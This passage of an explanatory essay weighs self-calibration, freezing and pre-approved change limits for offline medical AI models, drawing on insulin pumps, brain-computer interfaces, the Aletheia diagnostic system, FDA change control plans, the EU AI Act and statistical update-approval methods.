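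In an invented example, a lactate sensor gives a signal of 12 units for a solution containing 1 mmol/L and 52 units for one containing 5 mmol/L. Each extra mmol/L therefore adds 10 units, on top of a constant 2. Three weeks later, the same solutions give 10 and 42, so each mmol/L adds only 8 units, while the constant is still 2. A patient's sample then gives a signal of 34. With the old conversion, the analyser would report 3.2 mmol/L. With the new one, it reports 4.0, a level at which many sepsis protocols call for urgent treatment.

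This is offline self-calibration in the full sense, and hospitals accept it as routine. They can do so because the solution contains 5 mmol/L of lactate regardless of what has happened to the sensor or which patients the hospital has seen. The correction is also limited, because the analyser normally stops reporting a measurement if its signal has moved further than the manufacturer allows.

The check covers only what happens inside the machine. If a nurse leaves an air bubble in the syringe, the oxygen reading can be wrong even though the sensor works perfectly. The solutions could be faulty too, so laboratories also test their analysers with samples from an outside supplier.

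### Automated insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it, and the right dose changes with food, exercise, illness and growth. An automated pump receives a glucose reading from a sensor under the skin, usually every five minutes. An algorithm predicts the glucose level, and the pump delivers more or less insulin to keep glucose within a target range.

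A pump with fixed settings works like a thermostat, but some insulin pumps also change their own settings. Omnipod 5 is worn on the skin and replaced about every three days. At each replacement, it recalculates its baseline delivery from the user's recent insulin use. The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, goes further. The user enters only a body weight to start it, and before eating tells it whether the meal is the usual size, larger or smaller. The pump calculates a dose, tracks glucose over the next few hours, and adjusts its dose for the next meal of that kind.

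Russell and colleagues published a randomised trial of the iLet pump in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. For 13 weeks, 326 adults and children either used the pump or continued their usual care. HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over the past few months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the pump and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Severe episodes of low glucose were somewhat more frequent with the pump, but there were too few to rule out chance. The trial tested the whole pump, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the changing settings.

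An insulin pump can check its doses against measured glucose. If it gives too little insulin at breakfast, the readings will be high by mid-morning, and it can adjust the next day's dose. It also records how much insulin it delivered, so it can account for the effect of its own doses. Wearers can also catch errors, since they can often feel low glucose coming on and can prick a finger to test the sensor.

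The standard is only as accurate as the sensor, though. Sleeping on the sensor can press fluid away from it and produce a falsely low reading, which leads the pump to cut insulin when it shouldn't. Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) also warn in *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* that models fed by glucose sensors can drift because of changes in the sensor as well as in the person wearing it.

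A sensor can correct itself too, if it sometimes gets a trusted value to compare with. In *TinyRBF*, a doctoral thesis on self-calibrating sensors, Saccani simulated glucose sensors on ten virtual adults for 15 days. A small model on the sensor updated itself whenever a reference value arrived. The average error was about 70 mg/dL with no correction, 16.5 with one reference a week and 8.5 with one every six hours. The model's parameters took up at most 196 bytes of memory. A small offline device therefore has enough computing power to calibrate itself, but someone still has to supply the reference values.

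### Brain-computer interfaces

An implanted brain-computer interface lets a paralysed person communicate by turning brain signals into text. The signals change from day to day as the electrodes shift slightly and nearby neurons behave differently, so users usually have to stop and copy out known sentences so that the software can relearn what their signals mean.

Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tested a way to avoid this with one participant, a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury. He had two arrays of 96 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls hand movement. When he tried to write a sentence by hand, a neural network called the decoder converted the electrodes' signals into probabilities for each letter. A language model turned these into likely words, and a larger language model chose the most plausible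 sentence.

The system used that sentence as a pseudo-label, treating its own best guess as the confirmed answer. It retrained the decoder to produce the corrected sentence from the same brain signals, mixing in older data so that the decoder wouldn't forget what it had learned. Retraining took about nine seconds after each sentence.

The researchers ran 15 sessions over 403 days. With self-recalibration, the system got 93.84% of words right, compared with about 73% for a frozen version tested in the same sessions. Accuracy stayed high even after breaks of several weeks. The participant could tell the two versions apart and preferred the one that recalibrated.

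Self-recalibration might have failed because a decoder that reads an "a" as an "o" and then trains on its own output can learn the mistake. The language model prevents most of this because it assigns a higher probability to "the cat sat on the mat" than to "the cot sat on the mat". In a later analysis of the recordings, the decoder got 19.2% of letters wrong when the researchers left the language model out of the retraining, compared with 4.8% when they included it. They also tried aligning each day's signals with those of the first day, without using any labels. This gave almost no benefit, with 23.0% of words wrong compared with 23.2% for no recalibration.

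In the same recordings, retraining on pseudo-labels, the system's own corrected sentences, worked nearly as well as retraining on the sentences the man was trying to write, with 3.7% of words wrong compared with 2.1%. But he was copying ordinary English from a screen. In everyday use, he might want to write a grandchild's unusual name or the name of a drug. The language model could replace it with a common word, and the decoder would then train on the wrong answer. Fan and colleagues also found that errors in the pseudo-labels carried over into the retrained decoder, so the method needs a system that is already mostly right.

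The year of use consisted of roughly monthly sessions with researchers in the room, and results from one participant can't show how well the method would work for other people. In later work on speech, Card and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 that a man with motor neurone disease had used a speech decoder for more than 248 hours, with 97.5% of words correct over about eight months. This makes long-term use at home look realistic, although they didn't compare a self-recalibrating decoder with a frozen one.

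### What these devices have that a risk model lacks

Each of these devices corrects itself against something that is unaffected by the part that drifts, such as a reference solution for a worn sensor or the English language for a shifted electrode. The table compares them with a model that estimates a patient's risk in a clinic with no connection.

| Device | What it adjusts | Standard of truth | When the standard is available | Who might notice a bad adjustment |
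|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-gas analyser | Conversion from signal to concentration | Sealed solution of known content | Minutes | Laboratory staff, using outside samples |
| Insulin pump | Insulin doses | Measured glucose | Hours | The wearer, from symptoms or a finger-prick |
| Brain-computer interface | Decoder weights | The patterns of ordinary language | Seconds | The user, who knows what they meant to write |
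| Risk model in a disconnected clinic | Predicted risk | The patient's outcome, if anyone records it | Weeks or never | Possibly nobody |

The last column matters because some errors are much harder to notice than others. A man who tries to write "water" and sees "waiter" knows immediately that something has gone wrong, but a nurse who sees a risk of 8% can't tell that it should have been 16%. Even if the patient later collapses, that doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because some patients with an 8% risk do collapse. The error shows up only across many patients, and a clinic may not see enough of them to detect it.

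Harris, Bonnici and colleagues (2022) argue in *Clinical deployment environments* that software inside a pacemaker runs in a constant and predictable setting, while a model that reads hospital records has to cope with new wards, different staffing and changes in the records themselves. A risk model's labels often come from those same records, so the standard it is judged against can change along with the patients.

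The German study hints at how this could happen. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues took their labels for sepsis and delirium from the diagnosis codes that staff enter at discharge, and left out some earlier years because of mislabelling. Their labels for kidney injury followed set clinical criteria. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. There were also far fewer cases of sepsis and delirium than of kidney injury, which could explain the difference. But if coding habits had changed, a self-calibrating model would have adjusted its risks to match, even if patients were as sick as before.

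Outcomes are much easier to obtain for some risk models. The Perth model predicts whether a child will be admitted, and the hospital knows within hours whether the prediction was right. An on-premise system that predicts kidney injury can compare its predictions with later blood tests. Both depend on a link to the hospital's records. If a clinic without this link sends its sickest patients to a hospital 60 kilometres away, it is least likely to find out what happened to those patients, whose outcomes it most needs for recalibration.

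The case for self-calibration is strong for some parts of a device and weak for others. A disconnected monitor could sensibly check its pressure sensor against room air every morning and correct any offset, but wait to recalibrate its estimates of patient risk until someone supplies data on patient outcomes.

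## The case for freezing the model

A device that recalibrates only when someone supplies outcome data is already frozen most of the time. Supporters of freezing would go further and have an offline system change only when a person installs a tested new version. They can accept that models go out of date, but they think a hospital can plan around a model that slowly gets worse and can't plan around one that changes while nobody is monitoring it.

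### Evidence belongs to a version

If researchers test a model on 2,000 patients and find it accurate, they have shown that the version they tested was accurate. Once the device recalibrates the model, the maker can still cite the study, but nobody has repeated it on the new version.

The more often a device changes, the less evidence a clinic can gather about each version. If a clinic sees 20 relevant patients a week, a device frozen for a year gives it evidence from 1,040 patients about one version. If the device changes every week, the clinic has evidence from only 20 patients per version, which is too little to tell a good version from a bad one.

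In *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) considered systems that learn continuously. They preferred periodic updates to the whole system, each after a full evaluation, over continuous updates "which may result in drift". They seem to use "drift" to mean changes in the model itself rather than in its patients. They still expected most models to need periodic retraining, and some to need training on a site's own data.

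In *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, Hillis, Visser and colleagues (2024) rank continuous automatic updates as the riskiest option, followed by separate updates made by people, then frozen models. They also point out that approval in the US and Europe rests mostly on old data, and that surveillance afterwards looks for malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths. Both checks would probably miss a device that made itself slightly less accurate. Neither group offers data on how much safer a frozen model is, so these are informed opinions.

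Researchers can answer these objections by testing how a device changes as well as the model it starts with, but only if the device learns from the same kind of data in everyday use as it did in the trial. The iLet insulin pump adjusted its own doses throughout its randomised trial, so the results apply to a pump that adapts, and every iLet gets frequent glucose readings wherever its wearer lives. A risk model that retunes itself in 200 clinics learns from whatever those clinics happen to record, so researchers can't assume that good results in five of them will hold in the rest.

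### The same answer at every site

Copies of a product that learn from local data will gradually diverge, until the same patient would get different answers in different hospitals. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, argue that people have paid too little attention to this, compared with change over time. A regulator would have to watch every copy instead of one product. And the more copies there are, the more likely it is that one goes badly wrong and damages confidence in all of them. If each of 200 copies had a 1% chance of this in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 87%. (The 1% is invented.)

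Federated learning could keep copies of the model identical, but it needs a network connection, so freezing the model is nearly the only practical way to keep them identical at offline sites.

A frozen model gives the same answer everywhere, but that answer can be better at some hospitals than at others. The Kawasaki disease model, for example, needed a different intercept at its second hospital. Hatherley and Sparrow similarly point out that a single model for all patients may work best for the largest group, or be second-best for every group.

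A frozen model can accommodate some of this. A technician could set the intercept for each site at installation, using data from that site's past patients, and record the value. The copies would then differ, but by an amount that people chose and can look up.

### Update opacity

People who use an AI tool learn when to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes this knowledge as a mental model that sorts cases into those the AI will get right and those it won't. For example, a nurse might learn that a sepsis alarm is reliable in most patients but useless just after surgery. Users build this knowledge over many cases, and an update to the tool can suddenly make it wrong.

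Hatherley (2025) bases an argument on this in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, using the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts who inspect a model can't explain why its output for the same input differs from the previous version's. Suppose a doctor enters the same findings for two similar patients a few months apart and gets two different diagnoses. The newer answer may be worse, because an update that raises average accuracy can still make some individual answers worse. The doctor has to choose between them without being able to check the reasoning behind either, and a tired doctor may simply trust the newer one because it is new. The update also leaves the doctor's sense of when to rely on the tool out of date, and that sense takes longer to rebuild if nobody can explain what changed.

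One objection is that human experts also change their minds, often without telling anyone, and medical guidelines change too. Hatherley accepts that such changes can cause trouble. During the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent, unexplained changes to advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. But a colleague can usually explain a change of mind when asked, and affects far fewer patients than a widely used model.

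He also finds problems with the obvious remedies. Most explanation tools describe only the current version of the model. Notes on each update are hard to maintain if the model changes every other day. Testing can show that the model has improved, but patients depend on the model and the clinician together, and the two can perform worse together even after the model improves.

Developers can also calculate an update's compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In a hypothetical test of 100 cases, the old version is right on 80 and the new one on 85, including 72 of the original 80. The compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.90. The new version is better overall, but it fails on eight cases where clinicians had good reason to trust the old one. Developers can require a higher score, but they usually have to give up some of the improvement.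 They also need confirmed outcomes to calculate the score.

Hatherley still doesn't recommend freezing the model. He favours interpretable models, whose workings a user can follow. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) rejects a complete halt to updates because a frozen model would stop fitting its patients. In the paper's hypothetical example, a manufacturer retrains a stroke tool after hospitals upgrade their scanners. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the tool now treats some elderly patients differently. Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know this fails to transfer a patient who needed specialist care. The paper proposes notifying clinicians whenever the system's measured performance differs from its performance at installation by more than a set amount. That would catch the stroke problem only if someone were measuring results for elderly patients separately.

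Update opacity is a weaker argument against the simplest kind of self-calibration. When the invented ward alarm changed its intercept, anyone with the old and new values could have worked out why a patient's risk fell. The nurses didn't have those values, and Ferrario and Hatherley count this as update opacity too, because information is of little use to a clinician who can't get it in time. But a message on the screen would fix that without freezing the model.

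Clinicians still have to relearn how the model behaves when a frozen version is replaced, and if that happens after two years, they have to absorb two years of changes at once. The advantage is that they know the date in advance, so the hospital can train them and watch closely for the first few weeks.

### Aletheia

Aletheia is about as close to a permanently frozen model as a working system gets. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (*Aletheia*, 2026) built it at Soroti University in Uganda for district hospitals and health centres. In places like rural Soroti, one clinical officer may see 80 to 120 patients a day, with less than five minutes for each. The officer types in the patient's symptoms, and the system suggests follow-up questions and then tests. It offers a likely diagnosis only after the officer enters the test results.

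The model has 3.09 billion weights, takes up 1.93 GB, and runs on an 8 GB laptop with no graphics card. An installation script downloads it once. After that, the software never opens an outgoing network connection, and it has no setting that would allow one.

A model this small will usually answer a request for a newborn's dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic, and it may get the number wrong. Walusimbi and colleagues didn't trust the model to follow an instruction to refuse, so they used ordinary code to check the officer's text before the model starts and block requests for doses and prescriptions. The code blocks only text that contains both a request and a hazard, so a note that the patient has already had 500 mg of an antibiotic can pass. It handled all 21 test inputs correctly, blocking 9 and passing 12. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a filter that got one input in ten wrong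 would still have about an 11% chance of a perfect score.

The filter is the part of Aletheia that benefits most from staying fixed. An inspector can read its code, and the filter's test results will still apply if someone replaces the model behind it.

There is much less evidence for the model itself. It ranked the right diagnosis first in 8 of 10 test cases and among its top three in all ten. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for ranking it first runs from 49.0% to 94.3%. Its suggested tests matched the expected ones only 20% of the time, though the scoring may have penalised some reasonable alternatives. The test cases came from the same hand-written templates as most of the training data, so real patients will probably be harder to diagnose. Two of the authors run the company that plans to sell Aletheia.

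The team also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions are correct. To calculate it, an analyst groups the predictions by probability, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its group. Suppose a model makes six predictions with a probability of 90% and three are correct, a gap of 40 percentage points. It makes another four with a probability of 60% and three are correct, a gap of 15 points. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30.

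Aletheia's calibration error was 0.275, an average gap of 27.5 percentage points, and its calibration was worst for critical conditions. With so few cases, this figure is also very uncertain. If a group contains only one prediction, with a probability of 80%, the gap is 20 points if the prediction is right and 80 if it is wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model could therefore score badly on ten cases. Walusimbi and colleagues sensibly tell users to treat the probabilities as rankings, but the screen still shows a bar for each diagnosis whose length depends on the probability.

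### A frozen model in a changing system

Each of the three steps in a consultation takes the laptop 40 to 60 seconds, so together they can use up half of a five-minute appointment. To save time, Aletheia can store answers and reuse them. After each step, the officer can save the answer, save a corrected version, or save nothing. The software offers a stored answer if a later patient has the same symptoms, age group and sex, has been ill for a similar time, and has matching details for that step. Walusimbi and colleagues stress that "[n]o parameter is updated" in this process.

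That is true of Aletheia's model, but the laptop as a whole still changes. Suppose that in March an officer corrects "malaria" to "typhoid" for a woman with a week of fever and stomach pain. In August a colleague enters the same details for another woman, and the laptop suggests typhoid. An identical laptop at the next health centre, without that correction, suggests malaria.

A person approves every stored case, so this isn't self-calibration. But the officer in March was thinking about one patient, and nobody tested whether the correction would suit the next one. The correction may have been wrong, or it may have been right in March but misleading in August, when malaria is more common.

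The case for freezing is therefore weaker for Aletheia than it first appears. The team tested the model without any stored cases, so its results don't cover a laptop that has collected hundreds of them. Laptops at different sites will also give different answers. The software protects clinicians' trust better, because it labels each stored answer with its date and source and always lets the officer run the model instead. To freeze the whole system, the team could let each laptop collect corrections but not reuse them until somebody had reviewed and tested them and installed the same set everywhere. Officers would then lose much of the time saving until the next visit.

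Freezing also requires a way to install the next version and to go back if it turns out worse, and Aletheia has neither. Walusimbi and colleagues leave updating and rollback as design questions for a larger system and don't include either in their plans for future work. The installation script may also fail to distinguish two versions, because it checks the file's size and a few bytes that identify the format, and two versions of the same model compressed in the same way would probably match on both.

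Until someone solves this, freezing Aletheia will preserve its bad calibration. If its probabilities for critical conditions are wrong today, they will be just as wrong on every laptop next year. Letting each laptop recalibrate its own model wouldn't obviously help, since the only feedback available is officers' corrections, which are opinions and not confirmed diagnoses. It would be better to test the model properly before freezing it, and the team plans a study of at least 500 patients.

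### The dispute over regulatory lockdown

The best-known argument against relying on frozen models appeared in *Science* shortly after the FDA proposed its first framework for models that change. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) asked whether a regulator should authorise only the version of a model it reviewed or also allow the model to keep learning. They argued that this choice does not address the central risks, which come from changes in patients and diseases and from the instability of the models themselves, and which remain when a model is locked.

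A frozen model can still fail when its inputs change. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* describes an algorithm that broke because a vendor's minor software release changed the format of the results it received. Frozen models can also be unstable. Even if a model always gives the same answer for the same image, slightly different lighting can change that answer, so the model may treat two nearly identical patients very differently. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to check that similar patients get similar treatment, and to put more effort into continuous monitoring and less into plans for future changes.

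Freezing a model removes some risks, including catastrophic forgetting. It leaves others, and a regulator who approves a locked model and then stops monitoring it hasn't made patients safe. Hatherley and Sparrow note that an attacker who feeds false data to a frozen model can affect only individual outputs, while the same attack on a learning model can corrupt everything it does afterwards. Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* quotes a warning from Babic and his co-authors about "subtle, often unrecognized parametric updates", which is if anything a reason to freeze. Faults are also easier to trace when the model is frozen. If its alarms double in a month, staff can rule out a change in the model and look for what has changed around it.

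Continuous monitoring is also hardest offline, where outcome data are scarce. The case for freezing is stronger at a health centre with no connection, where staff may never catch a bad adjustment, than at a connected hospital that monitors its models well, where they could catch one within weeks.

Freezing the model does depend on somebody supplying new versions. At the Perth children's hospital, two updates a year gave most of the benefit of weekly ones, but a model that nobody ever updates gets none of it. A maker could give each frozen version an expiry date, as drug companies do with medicines, and have the laptop show a warning after that date. The laptop probably shouldn't shut the system down, because an officer with no other guidance may be better off with an old model than with none.

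## The case for changes within limits approved beforehand

A device can be allowed to change within approved limits, which is a middle option between freezing it and letting it change however its data suggest. Before the device goes on sale, its maker and a regulator can agree on which settings it may change, how far, and what tests each change must pass. The device can then adapt to its data but can't make changes outside those limits.

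Blood-gas analysers already work in roughly this way, since they normally stop reporting a measurement if the sensor has drifted too far. It is less clear whether limits can make self-calibration safe for a model that estimates risk, because there is no sealed reference solution to check it against.

### Limits for a ward alarm

The invented ward alarm lowered its intercept by 0.75 after some quiet months, so a patient who would have scored 30% scored 17% and no longer reached the alarm's 20% threshold. If the approved limits had let the intercept move by at most 0.5 from its original value, and only after 50 more patients had deteriorated, the same patient would have scored 20.6% and still set off the alarm. Patients with original scores between 20% and 29% would still have lost their alarms, so the limit reduces the harm from a wrong correction but doesn't eliminate it.

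The limit also restricts correct changes. The death rate in Levy and colleagues' COVID-19 data roughly halved, which calls for a correction of about 0.9. A device limited to 0.5 would have made a little over half of that correction and continued to overestimate. The maker can't know in advance which kind of change is coming, so no single limit is right for both. The limit probably makes more sense as the point at which a person has to investigate than as the largest correction a device could ever need.

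It also matters where the maker measures the limit from. If the intercept may move by 0.1 a month from its last value, it can fall by 1.2 in a year, which would lower a patient's score from 30% to 11%.

### The FDA's change control plans

In the US, a maker normally needs to make a new submission to the FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024, makers had filed 53,315 supplements for the 1,678 devices approved through the FDA's strictest route, or about 32 per device. An optional predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a maker get a list of future changes authorised together with the device. The FDA proposed the idea for AI in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law for all kinds of device in December 2022.

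The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and now lists an August 2025 edition as current. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise the August edition for a law firm, and the main elements they describe also appear in the December one. The details that follow are in the December 2024 text.

A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the device should reach after it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. For example, "retrain on new data from the same sensors to reduce false alarms" could qualify, but "improve accuracy over time" would be too vague. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

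The modification protocol then sets out, for each change, where new data will come from, how the maker will retrain and test the model, and how users will receive the update and hear about it. The maker must set the pass mark before seeing the results. If a change fails its tests, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. The maker may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

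The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together. Changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together. For example, one update might smooth a noisy heart-rate signal, and another might require the signal to stay high for longer before an alarm sounds. Each could delay the alarm by an acceptable 20 seconds, but the combined delay of 40 seconds might be too long.

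When the maker later wants to change the device, it checks whether the change is on the list and whether its staff followed the protocol. If so, it documents the change and releases it without asking the FDA again. Otherwise, it will probably need a new submission. Departing from the plan generally makes a device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can then seize it or go to court.

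The FDA's hypothetical examples show how strict these limits are. In one, the maker of an intensive-care monitor may retrain its model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's. After retraining, the maker finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise or release this apparent improvement as a new function without a new submission, because nobody agreed beforehand how to test such predictions.

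In another example, software recommends ventilator settings. The plan allows retraining for particular sites, but the maker can't obtain the reference standard named in the protocol and uses a different one. The retraining therefore needs a new submission, even though the plan allows this type of change. An offline clinic could easily have the same problem. If the protocol requires a laboratory diagnosis and the clinic can supply only a clinical officer's opinion, retraining on that opinion falls outside the plan.

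### Automatic changes and local changes

The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as changes that people review. The FDA acknowledges that automatic changes are more complex but says it will consider plans that include them. It suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" on how far the changes can go. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024), a set of slides by an FDA official, lists what the agency would probably look at, including how specific the changes can be when an algorithm keeps adapting, how the maker will monitor performance across sites, and how users will find out that the device has changed.

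Plans can also allow different changes on different devices, but the maker has to state which local conditions justify a change and how often changes will happen. In the FDA's public webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials urged makers to talk to the agency before submitting a plan with automatic or local changes, and self-calibration in 200 separate clinics would involve both.

Version control applies to both the plan and the device. The FDA puts the plan's title and version number in the authorisation letter, and a device can have only one authorised plan at a time, so a maker who wants to widen a limit generally needs a new submission. The FDA also wants the labelling to describe the version of the device the user has, including any site-specific changes. This is manageable when a maker releases two versions a year. If 200 devices each adjust themselves monthly, they produce 2,400 changes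 a year, and the guidance doesn't specify whether each new intercept would count as a new version. A device could meet the aim of the labelling rule by showing its current settings on screen, but the maker would have to agree this with the FDA.

Few AI devices have a plan of any kind. Carvalho counted 15 by the end of 2024, out of 1,016 authorised AI devices. Most of the 53 devices with plans did not use AI. The number of AI devices with plans has probably grown since, but even several times as many would be a small minority.

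A plan also doesn't mean that the device changes itself. In each of the FDA's six example devices, the maker develops and tests the update, and the device doesn't change its own model. The iLet and Omnipod 5 insulin pumps, both sold in the US, do adjust their own dosing, but the FDA reviewed how they do so as part of the algorithm. There is no well-documented case of an authorised diagnostic or risk model that retrains itself at a hospital and puts the result into use without human review. One could exist without attracting much notice, because makers may leave commercially confidential details of their plans out of public summaries.

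### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the maker did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the maker determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial under Article 43(4).

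A maker could therefore document that an intercept may move by up to 0.5, have that limit assessed with the rest of the device, and let the device make the change later. Article 15(4) also requires makers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

European makers have less guidance on what they can include. Carvalho criticises the Act for not making clear which changes count as substantial, and notes that Article 96 leaves the European Commission to write guidelines. The Act doesn't replace the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules on changes to a device, so a maker could satisfy Article 43(4) and still need approval under that regulation.

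These parts of the AI Act don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2027, but the Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, which include most AI medical devices. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly. If that becomes law, the medical device rules will have to cover self-changing devices instead.

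### A guarantee against doing worse

Regulators can require a maker to set limits, but the maker still needs a way to choose changes that won't make the device worse. Jean Feng, a biostatistician at the University of California, San Francisco, has led much of the statistical work on this. Feng and colleagues called methods for continual updating "still nascent" in their 2022 paper on hospital quality control.

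Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, a team that included FDA researchers, proposed one of the most developed methods, a form of online recalibration. "Online" here means that the method updates as each new outcome arrives, not that it uses the internet. They wanted a mathematical guarantee that the updated predictions would be, on average, almost as good as the locked model's or better.

Ordinary logistic recalibration finds the single intercept a and slope b that best fit recent patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues consider many possible pairs and give each a weight. The weights initially centre on a = 0 and b = 1, which leave the locked model unchanged. After each patient's outcome, the method multiplies each pair's weight by the probability that pair had given to that outcome, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The next prediction is the weighted average of all the pairs'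 predictions. A handful of patients can't move the weights far, so chance variation is less likely to distort the predictions.

In an invented example with only two candidates, the locked model gives a patient a 20% risk and a recalibrated version gives 10%. Each starts with half the weight, so the system reports 15%. The patient stays well. The locked model had given this outcome a probability of 80% and the recalibrated version 90%, so their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. After the weights are rescaled to add up to 100%, the locked model has 47% and the recalibrated version 53%.

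The guarantee uses a penalty called log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%.

In the two-candidate example, the probability that the combined system gives to a whole series of outcomes is the average of the two candidates' probabilities, so it is at least half of the locked model's. Halving a probability adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log loss. The combined system's total log loss is therefore at most 0.69 higher than the locked model's, which over 1,000 patients is an average of less than 0.001 per patient. This limit holds even if the patients change suddenly or the recalibrated version is useless.

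The real method has to spread its starting weight over a continuous range of settings, so its possible extra penalty is larger and grows slowly with the number of patients. That penalty, averaged per patient, still shrinks towards zero.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues tested two versions. The simpler one treats the correct a and b as constant, so it responds slowly to a change that comes after thousands of patients. The second allows the correct values to shift from time to time. In simulations, they measured miscalibration with an index on which 0 is perfect. The locked model scored 0.828, the simpler version 0.265 and the second 0.241.

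The researchers also tested the methods on real patient data, predicting chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease that makes breathing difficult. The average AUC was 0.904 for the locked model, compared with 0.924 and 0.925 for the two updating methods. This modest gain came from more than recalibration, because the system combined the locked model with a decision-tree model that the researchers kept refitting to new data. A clinic device that could change only its intercept and slope shouldn't be expected to rank patients better.

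A bigger caveat is that the guarantee applies only to the average over all patients. In another invented case, the true risk of 900 low-risk patients has fallen to 4%, but the locked model still predicts 10%. Another 100 patients have a true risk of 30%, which the model predicts correctly. Lowering the intercept by 0.75 reduces the total expected log loss by about 22 in the first group and raises it by about 5 in the second. The average clearly improves, but all 100 high-risk patients now score 17% and no longer trigger an alarm. The guarantee doesn't include a separate test for high-risk patients, so a maker who wants to protect them has to add one.

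### How acceptable updates add up

A series of small declines can also pass a test that would have caught one large decline. This is a known problem in drug trials, where researchers often test whether a new drug is "non-inferior", meaning no more than a set margin worse than an existing one. If drug B passes despite being slightly worse than drug A, and researchers then compare drug C only with drug B, the accepted standard can fall a little each time, which statisticians call bio-creep.

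Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the same problem for AI in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). They simulated policies that automatically accept or reject a series of proposed updates. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies with no guarantee on their error rates.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a device starts with a sensitivity of 90% and each update may lose up to one percentage point compared with the version before it. After ten updates that each meet this limit, sensitivity could be 80%. If the maker instead compares every update with the original and keeps the same margin, sensitivity can't fall below 89%.

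Comparing only with the original can also miss a drop in performance. If earlier updates had raised sensitivity to 95%, an update that cut it back to 89% would pass. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which would catch this drop as well as the slow decline.

Chance can also let bad updates through. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a harmful update, and a device proposes ten harmful updates, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, assuming independent tests. The policies that Feng, Emerson and Simon designed address this by setting an allowance for errors. Each test uses up part of the allowance, and a successful update can restore some of it, so if a device keeps proposing updates with little success, the next one is harder to get accepted. One policy limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the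 other limits the proportion of bad approvals. In the simulations, both controlled bio-creep while still accepting most of the useful updates.

But the proofs of these limits assume a stable population and data source, whereas a device recalibrates itself mainly because its patients have changed. The online recalibration guarantee holds when patients change, but only for average log loss. Makers can't yet combine these results to promise that a device will keep its sensitivity as its patients change.

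### Limits without a connection

The tests in a plan need confirmed outcomes, and a single clinic collects them slowly. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a maker needs about 3,500 patients who had the event. A clinic that sees 20 relevant patients a week, one of whom has the event, would take 66 years to collect that many. Comparing two versions on the same patients requires fewer. If the versions disagree on 2% of the patients who have the event, about 770 such patients would be enough to measure the difference in sensitivity with the same precision, but the clinic would still need nearly 15 years to collect them.

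Across 200 such clinics, the same 3,500 patients would accumulate in about 17 weeks. A maker could collect their outcomes during visits, test one update on all the data, and install it everywhere under its change control plan. The devices would not change between visits, and the maker would still avoid the delay of a new FDA submission. For most offline risk models, this looks like a better use of such a plan than letting each device adjust itself.

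To avoid the shortage, a maker might store a few thousand old cases with known outcomes on each device and require every update to pass a test on them. This would catch a badly broken update, such as one that made the model miss a common illness, but it works poorly for recalibration. If 10% of the stored patients had the event and only 5% of the clinic's current patients do, a correct new intercept will make the predictions too low on the stored cases, so it will fail the test. The test would be most reliable when patients hadn't changed and the device had no drift to correct.

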